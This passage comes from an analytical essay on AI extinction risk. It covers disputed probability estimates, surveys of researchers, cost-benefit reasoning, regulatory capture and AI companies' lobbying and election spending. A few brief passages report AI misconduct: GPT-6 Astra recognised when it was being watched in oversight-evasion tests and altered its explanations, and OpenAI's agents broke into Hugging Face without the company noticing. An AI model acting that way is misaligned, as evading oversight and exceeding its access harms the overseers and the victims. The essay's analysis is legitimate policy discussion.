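The evidence since then counts somewhat against LeCun's view. The L.A. Times reports that AI systems have already helped to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, which is a substantial achievement for text prediction. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check an answer, so these successes are weaker evidence about planning in the physical world.

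If LeCun is right about language models, the danger is probably further off but not necessarily small, because he is trying to build the planning ability and physical understanding that he says current models lack. His optimism then depends on engineers being able to build reliable limits into systems with these abilities, and he can't demonstrate this until those systems exist.

### Earlier alarms

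In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage in fluent English, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, and by November it had published the full model, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who distrust today's warnings often cite this episode, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and its release did no great damage.

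The episode shows that an AI company can overestimate the danger of its own product. But OpenAI's fear in 2019 was about propaganda, not extinction, and the company presented the delay as a precaution it took because it was unsure. The fear may also have been premature rather than wrong. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2024 what worried them most, misinformation was among the most common answers.

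Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would advance. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, thought such capabilities were decades away. Forecasters whose predicted dates keep passing without incident deserve less trust. But past false alarms are a poor guide to the risk of extinction itself, because whatever that risk is, anyone alive to look back will find only alarms that were false or that people heeded in time.

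### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. They don't claim that the risk is zero, or that it is wrong in principle to assign a probability to a unique event.

Most risk estimates use past cases. An insurer predicts your chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but we can't learn from either whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

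A good theory can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns include future inventions and how governments will respond to them. (Records of past harm wouldn't help much either. As titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains, a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology and not the future systems that people fear.)

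Estimates of the risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster" put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Among the AI experts, the middle half of answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

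Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that track records can't settle whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Their forecasts differ on only about 1 event in 100, and on those by very little. If ε is the second forecaster's floor of 0.01, she scores worse by an average of roughly ε² per event under the logarithmic scoring rule, while luck makes individual scores vary far more than that. Detecting a difference of size d through such noise takes on the order of 1/d² events, so here it takes about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the difference is only about ε³, and detecting it would take about a trillion.

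So a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks ten-thousandfold and still look excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, which makes it safer to guess high. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such numbers, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and they can't examine a hunch.

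Bengio agrees that nobody has a quantitative model of the future of AI. He considers experts' estimates an important signal, about as trustworthy as economists' long-term forecasts, but says they should not drive policy alone. He gives more weight to asking what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence with dangerous goals, because it could acquire such goals in several ways, most simply from a person. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a similar middle position. He finds little empirical evidence behind the probabilities but notes that policymakers have other tools for handling uncertainty.

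The two sides also disagree about Pascal's wager, which holds that you should believe in God even if his existence is very unlikely, because the loss if you're wrong is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the idea that extinction would be so bad that preventing it must always come first. Bengio replies that 5%, the median in an earlier survey of AI researchers, isn't a tiny probability, and that the losses needn't be infinite for the risk to deserve attention. His point about losses is good, but the 5% figure doesn't quite answer the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the researchers made it up.

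A reader commenting under the essay pointed out a weakness in their position. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can know which policies would raise it. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader reasonably asked whether a policy shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

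### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It collected the latest answers, from 1,580 researchers, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median answer to the question about extinction was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to the Czech site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and another quarter were at or above 25%. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

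People often misstate the question behind the 10% figure. Aaron Scher of MIRI, for example, told TVW that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question covered both extinction and a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, so a future in which everybody survives under the rule of machines would also count.

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and 1,489 answered this question. Worried researchers may have been more willing to take part, or they may have been too busy, so nobody knows whether the low response rate raised or lowered the result. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate its robustness because they misunderstand its method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a result of 5% from the 2023 round, which had 2,778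 respondents. The rise to 10% is weak evidence of a trend, because the two rounds had different respondents and people often give round numbers like 5% and 10% when they are guessing.

(Language models give a similar figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports putting the same question to 241 of them. That probably adds little independent evidence, since the models learned from text in which people discuss these very estimates.)

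The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London gives a very different impression. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents to say in their own words what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). In the same survey, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks.

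This survey also has a low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it. Their categories also affect the headline figure, because they counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Adding all three would bring the total to at most about 10%, and some of those answers were about more ordinary problems.

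The two results are compatible because AI Impacts asked how likely one particular outcome is, while University College London asked which worry comes first. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as his main worry, because he sees it every day or expects to be able to do something about it. Another might give extinction only a 2% chance and still name it as his main worry, because it would be so much worse than anything else.

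The question format also contributes to the difference in answers. A question that asks for the probability of extinction makes everyone consider extinction, including people who never think about it, and asks for a number even from those with no basis for one. An open question records whatever concern is foremost in people's minds. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI Impacts' framing hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of risk, but their own open question can't show how seriously people take their second worry. The samples also differ. AI Impacts recruited people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, while the London sample included people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it.

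The Cybernews survey shows both patterns among the same 103 people. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, yet the largest group, 37.9%, named malicious use by humans as the main danger of the next ten years. The survey is small but recent. The two large ones date from 2024, so they don't reflect what researchers think after the events of 2026.

The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and some said too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

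Readers can easily mistake surveys about catastrophe for surveys about extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Their examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if the losses were large enough.

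### A worked example

Suppose that the probability of extinction is p without a rule, and that the rule would cut it by a fraction r. If L is the loss from extinction and C is what the rule costs, the rule is worth having when

p × r × L > C

If p is 0.1% and r is 1%, the rule lowers the risk from 0.1% to 0.099%. Suppose L is the value of 340 million lives, roughly the population of the United States, at $10 million each, which is close to the figure American agencies use when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its price. L is then $3.4 quadrillion, and the benefit is 0.001 × 0.01 × $3.4 quadrillion, or about $34 billion. The rule saves 3,400 lives on average.

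This calculation counts only people now living in the United States, and it avoids the problem with Pascal's wager because it doesn't depend on infinite losses. A reporting requirement that cost the industry a few hundred million dollars would easily pass this test.

The objection is that the answer depends on a number somebody invented. With r fixed at 1%, the benefit changes like this:

| Assumed p | Where the figure comes from | Benefit |
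|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | A forecaster who says one in a million | $34 million |
| 0.1% | The assumption above | $34 billion |
| 0.38% | The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament | $129 billion |
| 10% | The median in the December 2024 survey | $3.4 trillion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100,000, and no evidence rules out either. The value of r is just as uncertain. If a rule shifted development towards less careful companies, r would be negative and the rule would do harm at any value of p. The meaning of p is also unclear, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted. It should be the risk without the rule, but companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, and some forecasters may have lowered their estimates because they expect governments to act.

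The reply is that a legislature has to decide anyway. If it rejects a rule that costs $1 billion and would cut the risk by 1%, it is acting as if p were below about 1 in 34,000, unless it has some other reason, such as a concern for freedom. The reply is right that refusing to estimate p isn't neutral, but that doesn't make $34 billion a real estimate of a law's value, and quoting it as one misuses the calculation.

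The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how large p must be for a policy to be worth its cost. For the $1 billion rule, the threshold is 1 in 34,000, and a person can judge whether they are confident that the risk is below that without having a precise estimate. A halt to frontier development that cost $10 trillion and cut the risk in half would be worth the cost only if p were above about 0.6%. That is higher than the median superforecaster's estimate and lower than the median AI expert's, so whether the most expensive policies are worth their cost depends on whose estimate you believe.

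### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Timnit Gebru, a critic of the AI industry, calls the talk of extinction a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. The present harms that concern these critics include biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

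Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as the claim that talk of extinction raises investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the discussion, and makes companies and politicians focus on the future at the expense of the present. (Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) They find the causal links weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also note that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives.

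The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big bang, low bar* why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe. He replies that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of child labourers. He thinks the two camps should be allies because both want public oversight of AI, and that their quarrel helps the companies that don't want oversight.

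These replies show that people can care about both, but limited attention might still prevent them from doing so in practice. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online survey experiments on 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

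One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

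Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it. On a five-point scale, their ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

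One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of comparisons, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third experiment repeated the measurement and found no significant effect, with an estimate slightly above zero. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses, though it doesn't rule out a small effect.

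The experiments don't show what happens after months of such headlines. Participants could also give every risk a high score, whereas a parliamentary committee with four weeks of hearings or an agency with a fixed research budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for institutions, including how they set agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention. Hoes was fairly cautious when the University of Zurich announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

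Testing the claim about institutions would take different data, such as counts of hearings, enforcement actions and research grants on bias and privacy before and after extinction became a major news story. September 2026 is a convenient dividing date. The critics would have much better evidence than they have now if work on present harms shrank after that date in the places that talked most about extinction but held steady elsewhere.

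## The objection that safety rules serve commercial interests

The companies that warn about AI also sell it, and some now ask for laws to regulate it. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, reports that the investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the 2008 housing collapse, calls the recent warnings "hype and puffery". Burry asks why firms racing to build more powerful systems would suddenly want the government to regulate them.

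People who share his suspicion usually mean at least one of these charges:

- Large firms want rules that smaller rivals can't afford.
- Warnings of danger advertise how powerful the product is.
- Companies use the language of safety to avoid stricter oversight.

A company that wants to price out its rivals would be expected to lobby for binding, expensive rules and resist exemptions for small companies. A company that talks about safety to avoid oversight would be expected to do nearly the opposite, offering voluntary promises and fighting anything binding. If a critic treats support for a bill as proof of the first motive and opposition as proof of the second, nothing a company does could count against the critic's theory. The charge that safety talk is advertising is harder to test against companies' positions on bills, because it concerns which dangers they mention and to whom.

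### How regulatory capture works

The modern theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). He started from the fact that a government can do things for a firm that the firm can't do for itself, such as forbidding a competitor to open. That power is worth a lot to the firms already in the market, so they will pay to influence how the government uses it.

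The public has little reason to fight a rule that benefits a few companies. Suppose a rule transfers $1 billion from 340 million Americans to five companies, so that each company gains $200 million and each person loses about $3. The companies will hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone will write to Congress over $3. Regulators also depend on the industry for technical information, and some hope to work there later, so the rules tend to shift toward what the industry wants even if nobody takes a bribe.

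Airlines are the standard example of regulation serving commercial interests. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, added that moral campaigners often help such laws pass, a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws and the bootleggers gave them money, without the two groups having to meet.

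Knowing whether an advocate of an AI law is a "Baptist" (a sincere believer) or a "bootlegger" (someone who stands to profit) doesn't settle whether to pass it, though people in the AI debate often argue as if it did. Companies can profit from a law that others sincerely support, and those profits don't show that the sincere supporters are wrong about the risks.

Meat inspection shows that rules backed by large companies can have mixed results. Chicago's large meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because European countries were restricting American meat, and inspection got them back into those markets. When Congress strengthened the system in 1906, the main dispute was over who would pay for the inspectors. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which is hostile to AI regulation, recounts that the packers got the Treasury to keep paying while the rules spread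 to their smaller competitors. Malone News treats this as capture, but the public also got inspected meat. Whether the public lost overall depends on how much the inspections improved safety and how many small producers they drove out.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. A good law that a company asked for therefore isn't capture. Their definition also covers lobbying to weaken rules, which Stigler's classic version leaves out.

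In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it. One said AI companies weren't yet making enough money from their products to care about barriers to entry, and another thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

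The experts said that companies influence policy mainly through ideas and access. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, such as persuading officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. Most didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy so far. The sample was small, and the interviews date from early 2024, before the largest companies asked for binding federal rules, so they are better evidence of how companies influence policy than of what the companies want now.

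### A compliance cost of $5 million

Suppose a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $5 million a year on audits, lawyers and reports. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with $50 million in revenue, which could be its whole profit, but only 0.01% for a firm with $50 billion. The large firm could sensibly support this law even if the audits were useless, as long as the expense kept a few small rivals away.

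An exemption for firms with revenue below $500 million, like the one in Illinois, changes the result a lot:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The heaviest burden falls from 10% of revenue to 1%, and the firms usually cited in the objection pay nothing. A firm just above the threshold still pays a share of revenue 100 times as large as the biggest firm's, but 1% of revenue rarely decides whether a company survives. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million also takes on a $5 million bill while gaining only $2 million in revenue. A fast-growing company would probably accept that, though a slow-growing one might not.

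The exemption leaves a gap in safety, since a company with few customers can still build a dangerous model. Lawmakers could base the threshold on the model instead of the company's revenue. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that today's frontier models will soon be ordinary, so a fixed model threshold would eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. He prefers to regulate frontier companies rather than individual models.

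It may also make more sense to compare the cost of compliance with spending on training than with revenue. A start-up that can pay $1 billion for a training run can pay $5 million for an audit, which adds 0.5% to the bill. But rules can cause delays as well. A six-month wait for a licence could ruin a company with a year's cash in the bank but would only delay a richer one.

Some rules would be hard to follow no matter how much a company spent. Townhall names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose from a federal approval process, but also says that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it can afford auditors. Meta's difficulty would be with its open-weight models. As Ball notes, once a developer publishes a model's weights, it often can't monitor how people use the model, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A law that required developers to monitor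 use or prevent the removal of safeguards could shut down open-weight models without costing their closed rivals anything.

The objection that safety rules keep out small firms is weak against an audit requirement with a $500 million exemption. It is much stronger against licensing, and strongest against rules that open-weight developers can't obey.

### What the companies asked lawmakers to do

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, was an early test. It would have placed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the industry fought even this "with all their might". The companies' positions on that bill and three later questions appear in *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), an overview by a critic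 who thinks the companies are even more opposed to regulation in private than in public:

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal override of state AI laws | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed | Supported | Signed |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | None listed | Supported, with a light federal framework | Signed |
| Meta | Registered "concerns" | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | Supported | Refused to sign |
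| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then neutral | Supported | Opposed | Signed |

Elon Musk of xAI endorsed SB 1047. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed New York's RAISE Act, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, also criticised it.

Reporters found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had lobbied against the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, although the companies seem to have avoided opposing it in public. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha persuaded their home governments to oppose it too. If the Act favoured large companies, you would expect the smaller firms to oppose it, but not the large ones.

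This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that large firms want heavy rules. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which they would have had reason to support if it protected them from competition. The record up to 2025 is much more consistent with the charge that large firms want to avoid oversight, especially their support for overriding state laws when no strong federal law existed to replace them.

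Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They annotated 100 news articles by hand and found 249 instances of what they count as mechanisms of capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating, all of which are arguments for fewer rules. The direction of these arguments matters more than the total, because the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs and the researchers consider capture an emergency.

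Anthropic is the main exception. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that large companies may want laws that require what they already do, because such laws cost them little and force competitors to do the same. SB 53 fits this idea because it requires developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic already had one. But OpenAI had one too and opposed the bill. A disclosure law that is cheap to comply with would also be a poor way to keep out rivals.

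OpenAI and Anthropic changed their positions in 2026. On 9 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four pending California bills, Malone News reports. In 2024, Amodei had argued against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" because AI testing was immature. By November 2026, his proposals included letting the government block a model's release, and even its training and use inside the company, if the risk was unacceptable, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). This power could keep out competitors, so people who suspect Anthropic of wanting a barrier have more grounds for suspicion than they did a year earlier.

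AI companies also have a plausible commercial motive for supporting safety rules. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that OpenAI and Anthropic lack "huge moats" against competitors. Open-weight models are cheaper to run than the best closed American models and, according to a September report from Mozilla, just over four months behind them. OpenAI reportedly now supports a bill to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would slow many of its open-weight competitors. Von Thun nonetheless believes that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held".

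Other explanations fit the timing as well. The change came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave the company a reason to take the danger more seriously, or at least to appear to.

Townhall's best evidence is Amodei's remark that the government should help arrange talks between competitors "for antitrust reasons". Companies that agree on how fast each will move are acting much like a cartel that restricts output. Ball, who argues against a central regulator, agrees that sharing safety information can create antitrust problems and says that some third party has to handle it. Sharing test results is much less worrying than agreeing on speed. We can't infer the motive from the proposal to slow down, because both a cartel and an honest safety plan fail if outsiders can ignore the agreement and catch up.

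A better test would be how companies respond to amendments that keep a bill's safety benefit but remove its commercial one. Townhall notes that *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for audits, which cost a large company little, but omits product liability, which costs more the more harm a product does. If Anthropic and OpenAI still supported a bill after Congress added liability and a small-firm exemption, it would be hard to argue that they only wanted a barrier. The suspicion would look justified if they withdrew their support.

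### Election spending

Three super PACs opposed to strict AI rules announced themselves in August and September 2025. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* gives their promised budgets. Leading the Future, which involved Lehane and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed more than $100 million. Meta put "tens of millions" into each of the other two, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project.

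In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

The money on the other side came largely from Anthropic. Shitlist Pro's *The AI Safety Racket Goes Full Tammany Hall*, an anonymous polemic whose figures may be unreliable, says Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. The group was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who favours AI safety rules and was running for Congress. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million on advertisements against him.

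If these sums are roughly right, opponents of strict rules committed more than five times as much money as supporters. The sums are mostly pledges and early spending, so they don't show how much each side had spent by the November elections. They are still enough to show that AI companies weren't all funding efforts for the same policy.

Brockman and Lehane are the strongest examples for people who think the companies praise regulation in public and fight it elsewhere. Both were involved in Leading the Future in 2025. In September 2026 Lehane called for binding national rules, and in November Brockman signed an essay arguing for limits on superintelligence. They may have changed their minds after July.

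### Safety measures as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how a safety measure can become a way to influence the law. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company avoids a law when it designs its technology so that the law doesn't apply, for example by training on synthetic data because privacy rules protect only data about real people. It changes the law when it gives legislators a reason to write a milder one.

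Their main example of changing the law is the testing of AI models. Companies promise to add protections if a model reaches a certain level of capability, and they call the tests behind these promises rigorous. When legislators propose to require such tests, the same companies call the science "nascent", or too new for binding rules. OpenAI took this position in 2023 and Anthropic did in 2024. More research then makes the voluntary tests look more respectable, and legislators can put off the law until the science matures.

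A test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions and still be too unreliable for a court to use in punishing somebody, so a company can claim both without strictly contradicting itself. But it should be able to say what result would show that the science is ready, because otherwise it can go on claiming forever that the science isn't ready.

Google told European lawmakers that open-source software mattered greatly to innovation and should fall outside the AI Act, and the final Act exempted much of it. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and non-profits, asked for similar exceptions to SB 1047. This doesn't prove capture as Wei defines it, because an open-source exemption may well be in the public interest. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a rule matching one group's wishes doesn't by itself establish capture.

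Tran and colleagues also looked for signs that companies influence officials by overwhelming them with technical material. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. So there is little sign that companies capture policy through written comments alone. The study didn't cover private meetings and dinners, which are among the channels that Wei's experts described.

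Yew and Judge acknowledge that the safety measures may still work. A company can run an honest test that catches a dangerous model and then cite that test to argue against a law. Critics who call all company safety work a sham are making a different claim that is harder to defend.

The same worry applies to outside evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes giving them desks, badges and company laptops, and names METR as an example of a suitable group. David Sacks and other critics reply that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. Hot Air argues more broadly that Amodei's associates dominate the whole AI safety world, so regulation through outside auditors would put his friends in charge. This objection has some basis. For example, the fund that directs Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn's donations supports AI safety groups.

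Yew and Judge compare the arrangement with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated and had every reason to be generous. The comparison is a fair warning, although an investor who funds safety groups may simply believe in them, and a campaign to slow Anthropic down is an odd way to increase the value of its shares. It would be safer for public money to pay the evaluators and for the government to choose them. Amodei's November proposal goes some way towards this by having government agencies, or organisations they license, do the mandatory testing. (In 1906, taxpayer-funded inspectors were what the meatpackers wanted. The same clause can be a favour to an industry in one case and a protection against it in another.)

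### Fear as advertising

The advertising charge is that warnings about AI's dangers promote the product, since a machine clever enough to destroy humanity could presumably also handle office work such as invoicing. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former congressman Adam Kinzinger argues that Altman's warnings about vanishing jobs make investors everywhere feel they must not miss the boom.

The charge is plausible for some warnings. A company that says "Our product will transform the economy, and society must prepare" flatters itself and gives up nothing. OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2 brought a small model a great deal of publicity, whether or not the company intended it.

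The argument that companies warn of danger to sell their products works less well for other warnings. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that misaligned behaviour in one internal test of computer use had fallen from 18.8% of outcomes with the previous model to 3.4%, which is ordinary advertising. But it also said that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that in tests of its ability to evade oversight the model had begun to recognise when it was being watched and to change its explanations. No business wants to hire an agent that does this, so a company that used danger purely to sell would presumably promote its model's power without mentioning the risk of losing control of it.

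The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI's agents were very capable hackers and that OpenAI hadn't noticed what they were doing. But Hugging Face had already reported the attack, so OpenAI's later account is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have disclosed voluntarily.

Frightening talk about AI can also hurt the companies that engage in it. Kinzinger attributes much of the public backlash against data centres to two years of such talk from the industry, and Townhall cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing for its stock market flotation would list backlash against AI as a risk. But Anthropic floated at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion soon after its chief executive's best-known warnings, which evidently didn't scare investors away. It is much harder to say whether the warnings attracted any, because Anthropic's revenue had also been growing quickly.

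The warnings in a prospectus are poor evidence of what a company's executives believe. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and lawyers prefer to list too many rather than too few. Anthropic would have had a reason to mention catastrophe in its prospectus whether or not its executives worried about it.

### Alexander's case against the corporate plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considers three stories in which the warnings are a trick to hype the product, to distract from present harms, or to obtain regulation that bans everyone except a few well-connected companies. He calls all three "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

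His first reason is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey with the 10% median. Most of its respondents were academics, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also points to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company. Others risked losing money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

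This is good evidence that fear of AI isn't a corporate invention. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as" concerned. To show that, you would want to compare company researchers with university researchers in the same survey. The AI Impacts survey's low response rate also weakens the evidence. Hinton is a slightly odd example of an unaffiliated expert, since he worked at Google until 2023, but he resigned to speak freely, which makes his concern stronger evidence that companies didn't invent the fear.

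Townhall argues instead that the outsiders aren't really outsiders. It says that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. It also says that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's message belong to people whose groups are supported by the fund that directs Tallinn's giving. These links suggest that many worried people know each other and share a few donors. They are much weaker evidence that any of them is pretending to be worried, and they can't explain the answers that hundreds of academics gave in a survey.

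Alexander's second reason is that the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei wasn't working in the technology industry, he took part in a discussion about the risk from superintelligence that fills a 62-page transcript. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate. That year he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body.

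Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is recognisably the one he was discussing nine years earlier, when he had no market position to defend. This is very strong evidence against the theory that he made up his fears to sell Claude, Anthropic's model. It doesn't show that his current proposals are free of self-interest, because somebody can hold a belief sincerely for 13 years and still prefer the version that suits his company.

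The argument also has to be made separately for each person, because the story that clears Amodei makes Brockman look rather worse. Hedley recalled that when he presented his plan, Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

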